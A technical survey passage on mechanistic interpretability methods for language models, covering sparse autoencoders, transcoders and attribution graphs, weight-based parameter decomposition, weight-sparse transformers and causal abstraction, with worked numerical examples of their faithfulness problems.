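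A third objection was that a human-readable translation may be enough. If the only red things are red squares and red circles, a researcher can add up their effects to find the effect of redness. One of the post's authors replied that raw neurons also contain all the information, and that the whole task is to find the right combinations. The objection seems reasonable for colours and shapes, where the combinations lose nothing, but it doesn't address structure that the model never uses. The authors agreed that they had no conclusive argument. Their alternative was to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations.

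### Different autoencoders find different features

The features an autoencoder finds depend on its size, which suggests that they are not simply the model's own. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed similar features already in the smaller dictionary.

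When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries can therefore contain combinations of features from smaller ones, as well as finer pieces of them, much as the sparsity penalty favoured "red square" over "red" and "square".

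Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per run, two runs shared only 30% of their features. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, two runs shared 42%, and even with nine runs, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others. Some unshared features still had clear, accurate descriptions, so a feature that is easy to interpret is not necessarily reproducible. Autoencoders that used the penalty in the formula above were more stable than those that kept a fixed number of features.

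*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a larger study by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), suggests that much of this instability comes from describing the same region of activation space in different ways. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Under their looser matching rule, a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the other runs. Most recurred in nearly every run, but a smaller group recurred in almost none.

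Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But together, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every run. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the whole three-dimensional space, but the highest similarity between a direction from one run and a direction from the other is 0.67, so a cut-off of 0.7 finds no matches. A claim about the space could therefore hold in both runs, unlike a claim about any single direction.

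### Interpretable features in random networks

Researchers often judge learned features by how well a language model can describe them. One model reads text on which a feature is active and writes a description. The feature is then scored on how well a model can use that description to predict which new examples activate it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether these scores depend on anything the network has learned in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

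In many settings, the trained and random networks had similar scores. For the largest model, their scores overlapped across layers, although the gap was wider in smaller models. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The other random networks still gave each word consistent activations, as random BERT did, and that can be enough for a feature to have an accurate description.

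Trained networks did have more abstract features. In their later layers, features responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in random networks mostly still responded to one token or a few. The scores largely did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues' result is about those scores, and they say autoencoders may well capture something a model has learned.

Korznikov and colleagues ran the reverse test on real models by randomising parts of the autoencoder. They fixed the dictionary's directions at random in one version, let them move only slightly from a random start in another, and fixed the encoder's weights in a third. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The editing result resembles Wang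 and Veitch's successful edits at random heads.

### Choosing features by their causal effect

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing interventions. The method starts with autoencoders trained on activations from many places in a model. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of learned features plus an error term for whatever the autoencoder missed. Because the error is included, the model's output doesn't change, and researchers can patch any feature as though it were part of the model.

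Marks and colleagues compare pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For this pair, the output score is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They use integrated gradients to estimate the effect of patching each feature's activation on this score, because patching every feature separately would take too long. Then they average these effects over the dataset, keep the features whose effects exceed a threshold, and do the same for the connections between features.

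Sparse feature circuits therefore use both kinds of unit. Candidate features come from the dictionary, their average effects determine which ones stay in the circuit, and their connections suggest what they do. For sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has", the circuit contains features that detect whether the main subject is singular. Some promote a matching verb directly, while others carry the information past the inserted clause, with help from features that mark where the clause begins and ends.

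About 100 features and error terms explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M on such tasks, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding numbers were 500 features and error terms and 50,000 neurons. These comparisons overstate the features' advantage, because a single error term can contain everything the autoencoder missed at that location. Removing the errors from the running totals that pass between layers severely disrupted the model. The clause circuit that Marks and colleagues examined by hand in Pythia had 86 nodes and explained only 21% of performance, so it is at most part of the mechanism.

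The features were also useful for changing behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then picked features that seemed to concern gender, and removing them helped the classifier judge profession on new examples.

Choosing features by their effect can remove irrelevant ones, but it can't fix a dictionary whose features don't match what the model uses. If the dictionary has features for "red square" and "blue square" but later layers read only "square", patching either feature could have a large effect. Both would then enter the circuit, although neither is the part that the model uses.

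### Transcoders and attribution graphs

It is also hard to trace how one learned feature produces another when an MLP lies between them. Each feature usually mixes many neurons, and each neuron responds in its own nonlinear way. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by replacing the MLP. A *transcoder* has an encoder and a decoder, like an autoencoder, but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to a model of cell data, gives the loss for each input as

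‖x̂ − MLP(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

Replacing x with MLP(x) is the only change, but it turns a description of activations into a proposal about a computation. It also uses more information about the model, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommended, though they doubted that current transcoders would solve every problem they had raised.

A *cross-layer transcoder* goes further. In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, each feature reads the activations at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If z(k) is the list of feature strengths at layer k, the predicted output at layer n is

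ŷ(n) = D(1→n)z(1) + D(2→n)z(2) + … + D(n→n)z(n),

where D(k→n) is the table of weights for what layer k's features write at layer n. This makes explanations shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven features that all concerned Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer.

Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features. When they replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with transcoders, its most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that were very easy for the original model.

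To study one prompt exactly, researchers build a *local replacement model*, which adds back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and holds the attention patterns fixed. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error term is 3. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, these errors are specific to the input, so the match holds only on that prompt. The match would be just as exact if the transcoder had predicted 2, because the error term would then be 8. An exact match on the output is therefore not evidence that the transcoder works like the MLP.

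An *attribution graph* shows how active features influence one another in this local model. The strength of a connection is the source feature's activation times a weight. If two features have activations of 2 and 3, and their weights into a third are 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 1 and −0.6, for a total input of 0.4. Researchers remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the answer. The graph is a hypothesis about a mechanism in one context, whereas Marks and colleagues' circuits average over many contexts.

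For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has parallel paths. One combines the final digits, 6 and 9, to get the answer's last digit, 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, and all the paths together give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to itself would give 92.

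The graphs don't show how the model determines where to attend. For example, when Claude was asked to choose the year World War II ended, it correctly picked option B. The graph attributed this choice mainly to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer, because that step went through attention.

### Matching the output by a different route

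An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* when its outputs agree with the model's, and *mechanistic faithfulness* when its steps do. Two sorting programs can return the same list after entirely different operations. In Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a transcoder makes this kind of mistake on a very simple problem. The original model turns each number in a list into its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

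|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

For example, −0.4 becomes 0 + 0.4. The transcoder trains on lists in which most numbers are zero and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. On this data, it learns almost exactly the right pairs of neurons.

Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the data, in one case as 5% of it. The original model has no special mechanism for p and processes it with three active neurons, one for each 1. The transcoder, however, learned a single feature that detects p and produces the whole answer. Training favoured this memorised answer because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The feature appeared only when p was repeated often enough and the penalty was strong enough.

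We can see the difference by giving the feature some simple numbers. Suppose it outputs

p × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2).

When the input is p, the ReLU gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is exactly right. If the third number drops to 0.9 while the transcoder's other features stay off, the original model's first three outputs are 1, 1 and 0.9, but the transcoder's are all 0.9, because changing one input changes the strength of the entire stored pattern.

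The *Jacobian* is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. Around p, the original model's Jacobian has a 1 where an input is paired with its own output and a 0 everywhere else. The memorised feature's Jacobian has a 1 for every pairing of the first three inputs with the first three outputs. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's, and the memorised feature disappeared, though some other features were still slightly off. He presents the work as very preliminary, and he expects that matching the Jacobian exactly would be a mistake in real models, where superposition probably adds patterns that aren't worth copying.

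### A Boolean circuit without its middle step

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, shows this with a small model that has a known two-step circuit. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it has to report whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Four neurons in the first layer check the pairs:

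e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The other two neurons do the same for c and d. One neuron in the second layer then computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without any active features in the second layer. Features in the first layer recognised complete combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly to the second. A feature such as

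ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

can do this. It equals 1 when the inputs are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and 0 for the other 15 combinations. Three more features of the same kind cover the other ways for both pairs to differ. The transcoder had replaced a calculation with a lookup table, even though the original answer depends on the intermediate results. A set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, kept the two steps.

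The penalty encourages this shortcut because it increases only slightly when an active feature writes to more layers. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty depends on the length of all the vectors that a feature writes, joined end to end. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joint length is √4 = 2. If four separate features each write one of those vectors, their lengths add up to 4. The penalty can therefore favor a sparser explanation that is less faithful to the model.

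The researchers found signs of the same problem in larger models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the two methods gave different explanations of how the model predicts the word "sell" in a well-known software licence. The single-layer graph showed both general features for present-tense verbs and features specific to the licence. In the cross-layer graph, it looked as if the model had simply memorised the text. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model wrote "selling" instead, which suggests that those features matter. But without a known circuit to compare against, nobody can be sure which graph is more accurate.

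### How much of a transcoder matches the MLP

Olah's test also applies to real transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders that cover single layers and found that many learned features were nearly copies of individual neurons. In the later layers of most models, these *neuron features* accounted for about half of all feature activity.

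In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone scored just as high, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05. Neuron features were also much more likely to reappear in another training run. In one layer, only about 22,000 of a transcoder's million features reappeared in a second run, close to the 20,480 possible neuron features, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. With one of the two training methods, the other features often stayed close to their random starting directions.

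Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLPs with only their most active neurons, adjusted by a small trained correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLPs' outputs better. Some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce therefore has little influence on behaviour, as we would expect from Bushnaq and colleagues' argument.

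The remaining features can still be meaningful. For 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while single neurons almost never did. In one example, three neurons that each responded to several things were active for the word "red", and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner features for the colour. It is unclear whether the model uses those combinations or the transcoder merely finds them in the data. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only Jacobians, which describe small changes, and didn't check how well the features predict the effects of larger interventions.

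### Checking a graph against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test in the original model, as in the addition example. If the graph implies that feature A activates feature B, suppressing A in the original model should weaken B. Across many pairs, the influence predicted from the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing a feature.

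They also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. These results support short paths in a graph much better than long ones.

The case studies are easier tests to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related features together, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and mainly checked whether other features rose or fell as expected. Many different mechanisms could produce those results. Changing activations along a direction can also send a signal through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, a problem known as the subspace patching illusion.

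A useful check has to test a point where two explanations disagree. In the Boolean model, disabling the neuron in the second layer would expose the shortcut, because the original model would lose its answer, while the transcoder's graph has no active feature there to disable. Changing an input wouldn't expose it, because the lookup table gives the right answer for every input. For the absolute value model, it is enough to lower one of the three repeated numbers slightly and see whether the other two outputs change.

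## Components found in a model's weights

The researchers at Apollo Research who doubted that activations reveal a model's own features suggested decomposing its weights instead. The weights help carry out the calculation that produces the activations. *Parameter decomposition* splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original and treats each piece as a candidate mechanism. It assumes that a model uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input, so removing the others should leave the output unchanged.

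### A matrix made of two pieces

The simplest pieces are *rank-one* matrices. A rank-one matrix multiplies one direction, u, by how far the input points along another direction, v. For an input x, the output is u × (v · x), where v · x means multiplying v and x entry by entry and adding the results.

Suppose a weight matrix with rows (4, −2) and (2, 2) receives only the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). The matrix is the sum of two rank-one matrices, P and Q.

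| | Reads (v) | Writes (u) | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Q | (1, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Whole matrix | | | (2, 4) | (6, 0) |

Each input needs only one of the pieces, although looking at the four weights one at a time would not show this. Splitting the matrix into its two columns also gives rank-one pieces that sum to the matrix, but then both inputs need both pieces. If the matrix is left whole, each input needs only one piece, but that piece does two jobs.

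### Faithful, minimal and simple

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned these considerations into a training method called *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. Each piece is a complete set of weights for the model, so it can extend over several layers. Training adjusts the pieces to meet three requirements:

- **Faithfulness.** The pieces must sum to the original weights. The penalty is the average squared difference.
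- **Minimality.** Few pieces should be needed on any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each piece affects the output, runs the model with only the top k pieces, and penalises any change in the output.
- **Simplicity.** Each piece should have a low rank and involve few layers.

Faithfulness here concerns the weights themselves. It is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, because two models with different weights can give the same outputs.

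Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. They expected to find five components, one for each column of the weight matrix. Standard matrix factorisations could find at most two, because the matrix has rank two. The new method found all five, pointing in almost exactly the right directions but about 11% too short.

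In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons computed 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. Most functions used several neurons, and neurons were shared between functions, but the method still found a piece for each function. Removing half the pieces usually made little difference as long as the relevant ones stayed. Some pieces computed part of another function as well, and this happened more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

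The method is impractical for larger models because each piece takes as much memory as the whole model. Splitting a model with 67 million weights into a thousand pieces would mean storing 67 billion numbers. Researchers also have to choose k in advance, and the results were very sensitive to that choice.

### Learning which pieces an input needs

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the computation required by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. It also replaces the fixed k with a *causal importance*, g, for each piece on each input. A small trained network predicts g, which ranges from 0 (any amount of the piece can be removed without materially changing the model's output) to 1 (all of it is needed).

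Training tests these predictions by multiplying each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece always stays intact. If g is 0.95, the test removes at most 5% of it, and if g is 0, it can remove any amount. Training penalises changes in the model's output, and it also penalises high importances, since otherwise it could succeed by marking every piece as essential.

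For the input (1, 1) in the example, P has an importance of 1 and Q has an importance of 0. The output is (2, 4) however much of Q remains.

Removing random amounts can expose errors that removing all the unimportant pieces together would miss. Suppose the decomposition also contains two pieces that output (5, 0) and (−5, 0) for the input (1, 1) and always cancel. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but keeping 80% of the first and 30% of the second adds (2.5, 0), so training can't treat both as unimportant.

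Masking pieces at random is also less likely to miss redundancy than removing them one at a time. If either of two pieces is enough to produce the right output, random masks will sometimes remove most of both, so training has to give at least one of them some importance. Which one it favors may be arbitrary, though. Bushnaq and colleagues note that self-repair could let a model produce the right output even without a piece marked as important.

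On the five-input network, the new method recovered the directions almost perfectly and the lengths to within about 1%. When the researchers added a step that passed the two squeezed numbers on unchanged, the new method found the two extra pieces they expected, while the older method failed.

In the network with 100 functions, both methods found 100 pieces in the weights leading into the neurons, but they disagreed about the weights leading out. The older method found about 100 pieces there, one per function. The newer one found 50 that always acted together, which amounts to a single mechanism of rank 50. The researchers now favour the single mechanism and attribute the older result to a poor choice of k. But they had been unsure which answer to expect, so this test is weaker evidence than one with an answer fixed beforehand.

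### Decomposing a language model

Random masks can still miss rare failures. If one combination of removals in a thousand causes an error of 10 and the rest cause none, the average error is 0.01. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that decompositions trained only on random masks could do worse than chance when the masks were chosen to cause as much damage as possible. They therefore added an *adversary*, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging way to remove pieces marked as unimportant.

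This method split 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 rank-one pieces. About 10,000 of these pieces remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

| Pieces kept | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, in full | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random amounts of unimportant pieces | 2.84 | 27% |
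| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column compares each version with the original model at an earlier point in its training. With random masks, for example, the decomposed model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. Small differences in loss can represent a lot of training, because late in training a model needs a lot of computation to improve slightly.

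The adversary changed the model's predictions much more. On Bushnaq and colleagues' measure, where 0 means no change from the original predictions, the difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal.

Requiring full resistance to the adversary may be too strict. Suppose 100 unused pieces each add noise to an output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. Normally the noise cancels, but an adversary that removes only the negative half raises the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by requiring the adversary to use the same masks on many texts at once, which makes it harder for it to exploit accidents in a single text. They don't know how much resistance is enough.

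The number of pieces in use was more stable than the pieces themselves. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas in transcoders it grew with the size of the dictionary. But when they repeated the decomposition from a different random start, the best match for each piece had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. Transcoders trained in the usual way learned directions that were much more consistent between runs.

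Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, it would be hard to call any one piece *the* mechanism for something.

### Six pieces or 150

For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues used two methods to find the components behind this prediction. With one method, six components were enough to produce it when all the others were removed, and the probability rose to 0.895. Four of the six carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely.

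The six-piece explanation fails when the adversary brings back parts of the other pieces, which can reduce the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005. The six can promote "her" but can't suppress pathways that favour other words. When the researchers required the explanation to withstand the adversary, it grew to 150 pieces, and the adversary could then reduce the probability only to 0.443. The small circuit scored better than the full model, which was therefore a warning sign. Other methods that search for small circuits by removing everything else at once could make the same mistake.

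The pieces can also span several attention heads. Query and key weights together determine where heads attend, and in one layer, a piece of the query weights and a piece of the key weights work together to make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Removing one head at a time would disable only part of this mechanism.

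Changing a piece can also change the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a piece that helps to complete emoticons, to make the model end them with "o". The edit worked, but they had deliberately picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports another experiment, in which tuning a single number destroyed a 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German text.

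*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a related method to split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, a model with a well-studied circuit, into 442,368 pieces. Removing one pair of query and key pieces strongly suppressed the attention pattern of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This connects part of the circuit to particular weights, although some mechanisms still seem to need a finer decomposition.

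### Between a statistical and a mechanistic unit

Researchers use ablation to test these pieces of a model's weights, as they did with the heads in the GPT-2 circuit, but they measure each piece's importance separately for each input. A piece that is essential on 1% of tokens and useless on the rest has an average importance of 0.01, but researchers can still see which tokens it matters for. They also set a stricter goal than a large average effect, since every permitted combination of removals should leave the output unchanged. Training only approximates this goal, but it makes it much harder for averages to hide redundancy and the effects of context.

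The vectors of a rank-one piece also partly describe its function, since v specifies what it reads and u what it writes. A rank-one piece is therefore more like a mechanistic unit than a head with a large patching score is. The vectors don't describe how pieces interact in the model's nonlinear steps. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs of connected pieces can't be used to calculate the model's output without the model itself.

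The network that predicts how much each piece of the 67-million-parameter model matters on a given input has over 500 million weights, going by its published dimensions. Removing pieces tests these predictions but doesn't explain why a piece matters on one input and not on another.

The pieces also depend on the data. Suppose the matrix in the first example received only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each input would need both P and Q but only one of the two columns, so the columns would be the better decomposition, even though the weights are the same. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, make the choice of inputs explicit. They decompose only what a model uses on selected inputs and leave everything else in one large catch-all piece, which also saves computation.

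Another choice is how to measure simplicity. A rank-one piece can still do two unrelated jobs, for example one when the input points along v and another when it points the opposite way. To encourage such pieces to split, the 2026 method adds a penalty proportional to

n × log₂(1 + n),

where n is the number of tokens in a batch that need the piece. A piece needed on 8 tokens costs about 25, while two pieces needed on 4 tokens each cost about 19 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely because it worked well, and they have no general measure of how simple a computation is.

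Researchers must also decide how heavily to penalise importance. If removing a piece increases the output error by 0.02, the piece is worth keeping at a penalty of 0.01 but not at 0.05. In an ideal network whose unused mechanisms had no effect, any tiny penalty would work, but real networks are noisier. In the 100-function network, a high penalty split the single rank-50 mechanism into roughly one piece per function. This splitting largely disappeared when the researchers later stopped the masks from going slightly below zero, so it was mostly a flaw in the training.

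### Training models with mostly zero weights

Researchers can instead train a model that is easier to separate into components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

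They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when everything else stayed at its mean activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

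The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The components in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in the task.

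Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes the nested list with two brackets. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of only 0.05, so the model would wrongly use one. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this error, even in the full model and in dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the mechanism than the circuit's small size.

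Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off between sparsity and prediction quality, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Their circuits for harder tasks were less tidy, with some concepts spread over several neurons that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues also accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful, and the six-piece explanation of "her" reinforces this concern.

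Sparse training may make single weights meaningful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparsely trained transformers can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights in dense models.

To connect this work to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

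## Components defined by their role in an algorithm

The vectors of a rank-one piece specify what it reads and writes, but researchers usually want to know what job it does. Philosophers of neuroscience have the related problem of telling the parts of a mechanism from things that are merely nearby. A finch's tail feathers are part of the finch but not part of its mechanism for singing.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

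In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for components called *mutual manipulability*. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* gives its two conditions: the component must be a part of the whole, and an ideal intervention on either one must be able to change the other. A song area in a finch's brain counts as a component of singing because silencing it stops the singing, and getting the finch to sing makes the area active. A tail feather doesn't count, because plucking it doesn't affect the song.

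Craver relied on Woodward's theory of causation, in which an ideal intervention on one thing affects another only by way of the first. But activity in the song area is part of the singing, so nobody can change the singing as a whole without also directly changing some of its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that this creates a dilemma. If the requirement is strict, no intervention on the whole qualifies as ideal, so mechanisms have no parts. If it is relaxed, wholes cause changes in their own parts, and being a part becomes a kind of causal relation, which Craver had wanted to avoid.

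Their own solution uses this problem as evidence. An intervention is *fat-handed* if it changes two things at once by separate routes. If every known way of changing the singing also changes something in certain brain areas, the best explanation may be that the singing consists partly of what those areas do. This evidence is indirect, since someone might still find a way to change one without the other.

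In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich replied by giving up the idea of acting on the whole. To "change the whole", an experimenter just supplies the input that starts the mechanism, such as the sight of a possible mate. A part is relevant if it lies causally between that input and the output. Harinen had made a similar proposal in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014) and concluded that many relations between levels are causal after all. Baumgartner and Casini reject the 2021 version too in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*.

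Researchers who study neural networks can mostly avoid this dispute, because they can easily test whether a part lies between input and output. But every layer of a language model lies between them, so passing the test reveals little about what the part does.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a component by its role in an algorithm. It describes both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables, with a rule for computing each one. An *alignment* assigns a part of the network to each variable of the algorithm and translates that part's activations into the variable's values.

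Researchers test an alignment with *interchange interventions*, which are activation patching experiments with a specific predicted outcome. They patch a component's activation from one input, the *source*, into a run on another, the *base*, then make the same swap for the matching variable in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. If the outputs agree for every swap, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, and the component plays the role of that variable.

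Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. A person might use an algorithm that first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Suppose the alignment places S at some location in the network. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the intervention changes S from 3 to 9, so the algorithm's output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

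Suppose three networks each have two hidden neurons and an output neuron that adds their activations. In each network, the alignment maps S to the first hidden neuron.

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Output for (1, 2, 3) | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | | | 6 | 12 |
| Network 1 | x + y | z | 6 | 12 |
| Network 2 | x | y + z | 6 | 9 |
| Network 3 | x + y + z | 0 | 6 | 15 |

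All three networks add perfectly, but the first neuron plays the role of S only in network 1. The average change in output over all ordered pairs of inputs wouldn't reveal this, because it is zero in every network. Swapping the base and the source reverses the sign of each change, so the changes cancel. The average size of the change differs between the networks, but it doesn't alone show what the neuron holds.

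The theory allows a wide choice of components. Setting two components must give the same result in either order, and setting one component twice must leave only the last setting. Single neurons, attention heads and directions at right angles to each other all qualify. Geiger and colleagues leave the question of which choice is useful to experiment.

### When only some swaps work

Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Three digits from 0 to 9 make 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. Network 2 gives the predicted output whenever the base and the source have the same y, as they do in 10% of pairs. A researcher who happened to use only such pairs would measure an accuracy of 100%.

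The 2025 paper defines the score as an expected value over a chosen distribution of interventions, so this mechanistic definition also includes an average over a population. Unlike an average effect, in which exceptions can cancel out, the score counts each swap as right or wrong against a particular prediction, so a score of 100% over all pairs means that every swap matched its prediction.

A network can also be right on every input and still fail some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right answer for all four of its inputs. Swapping each of two intermediate variables over all 16 ordered pairs of inputs makes 32 tests, and the network fails six of them, for a score of 81.25%.

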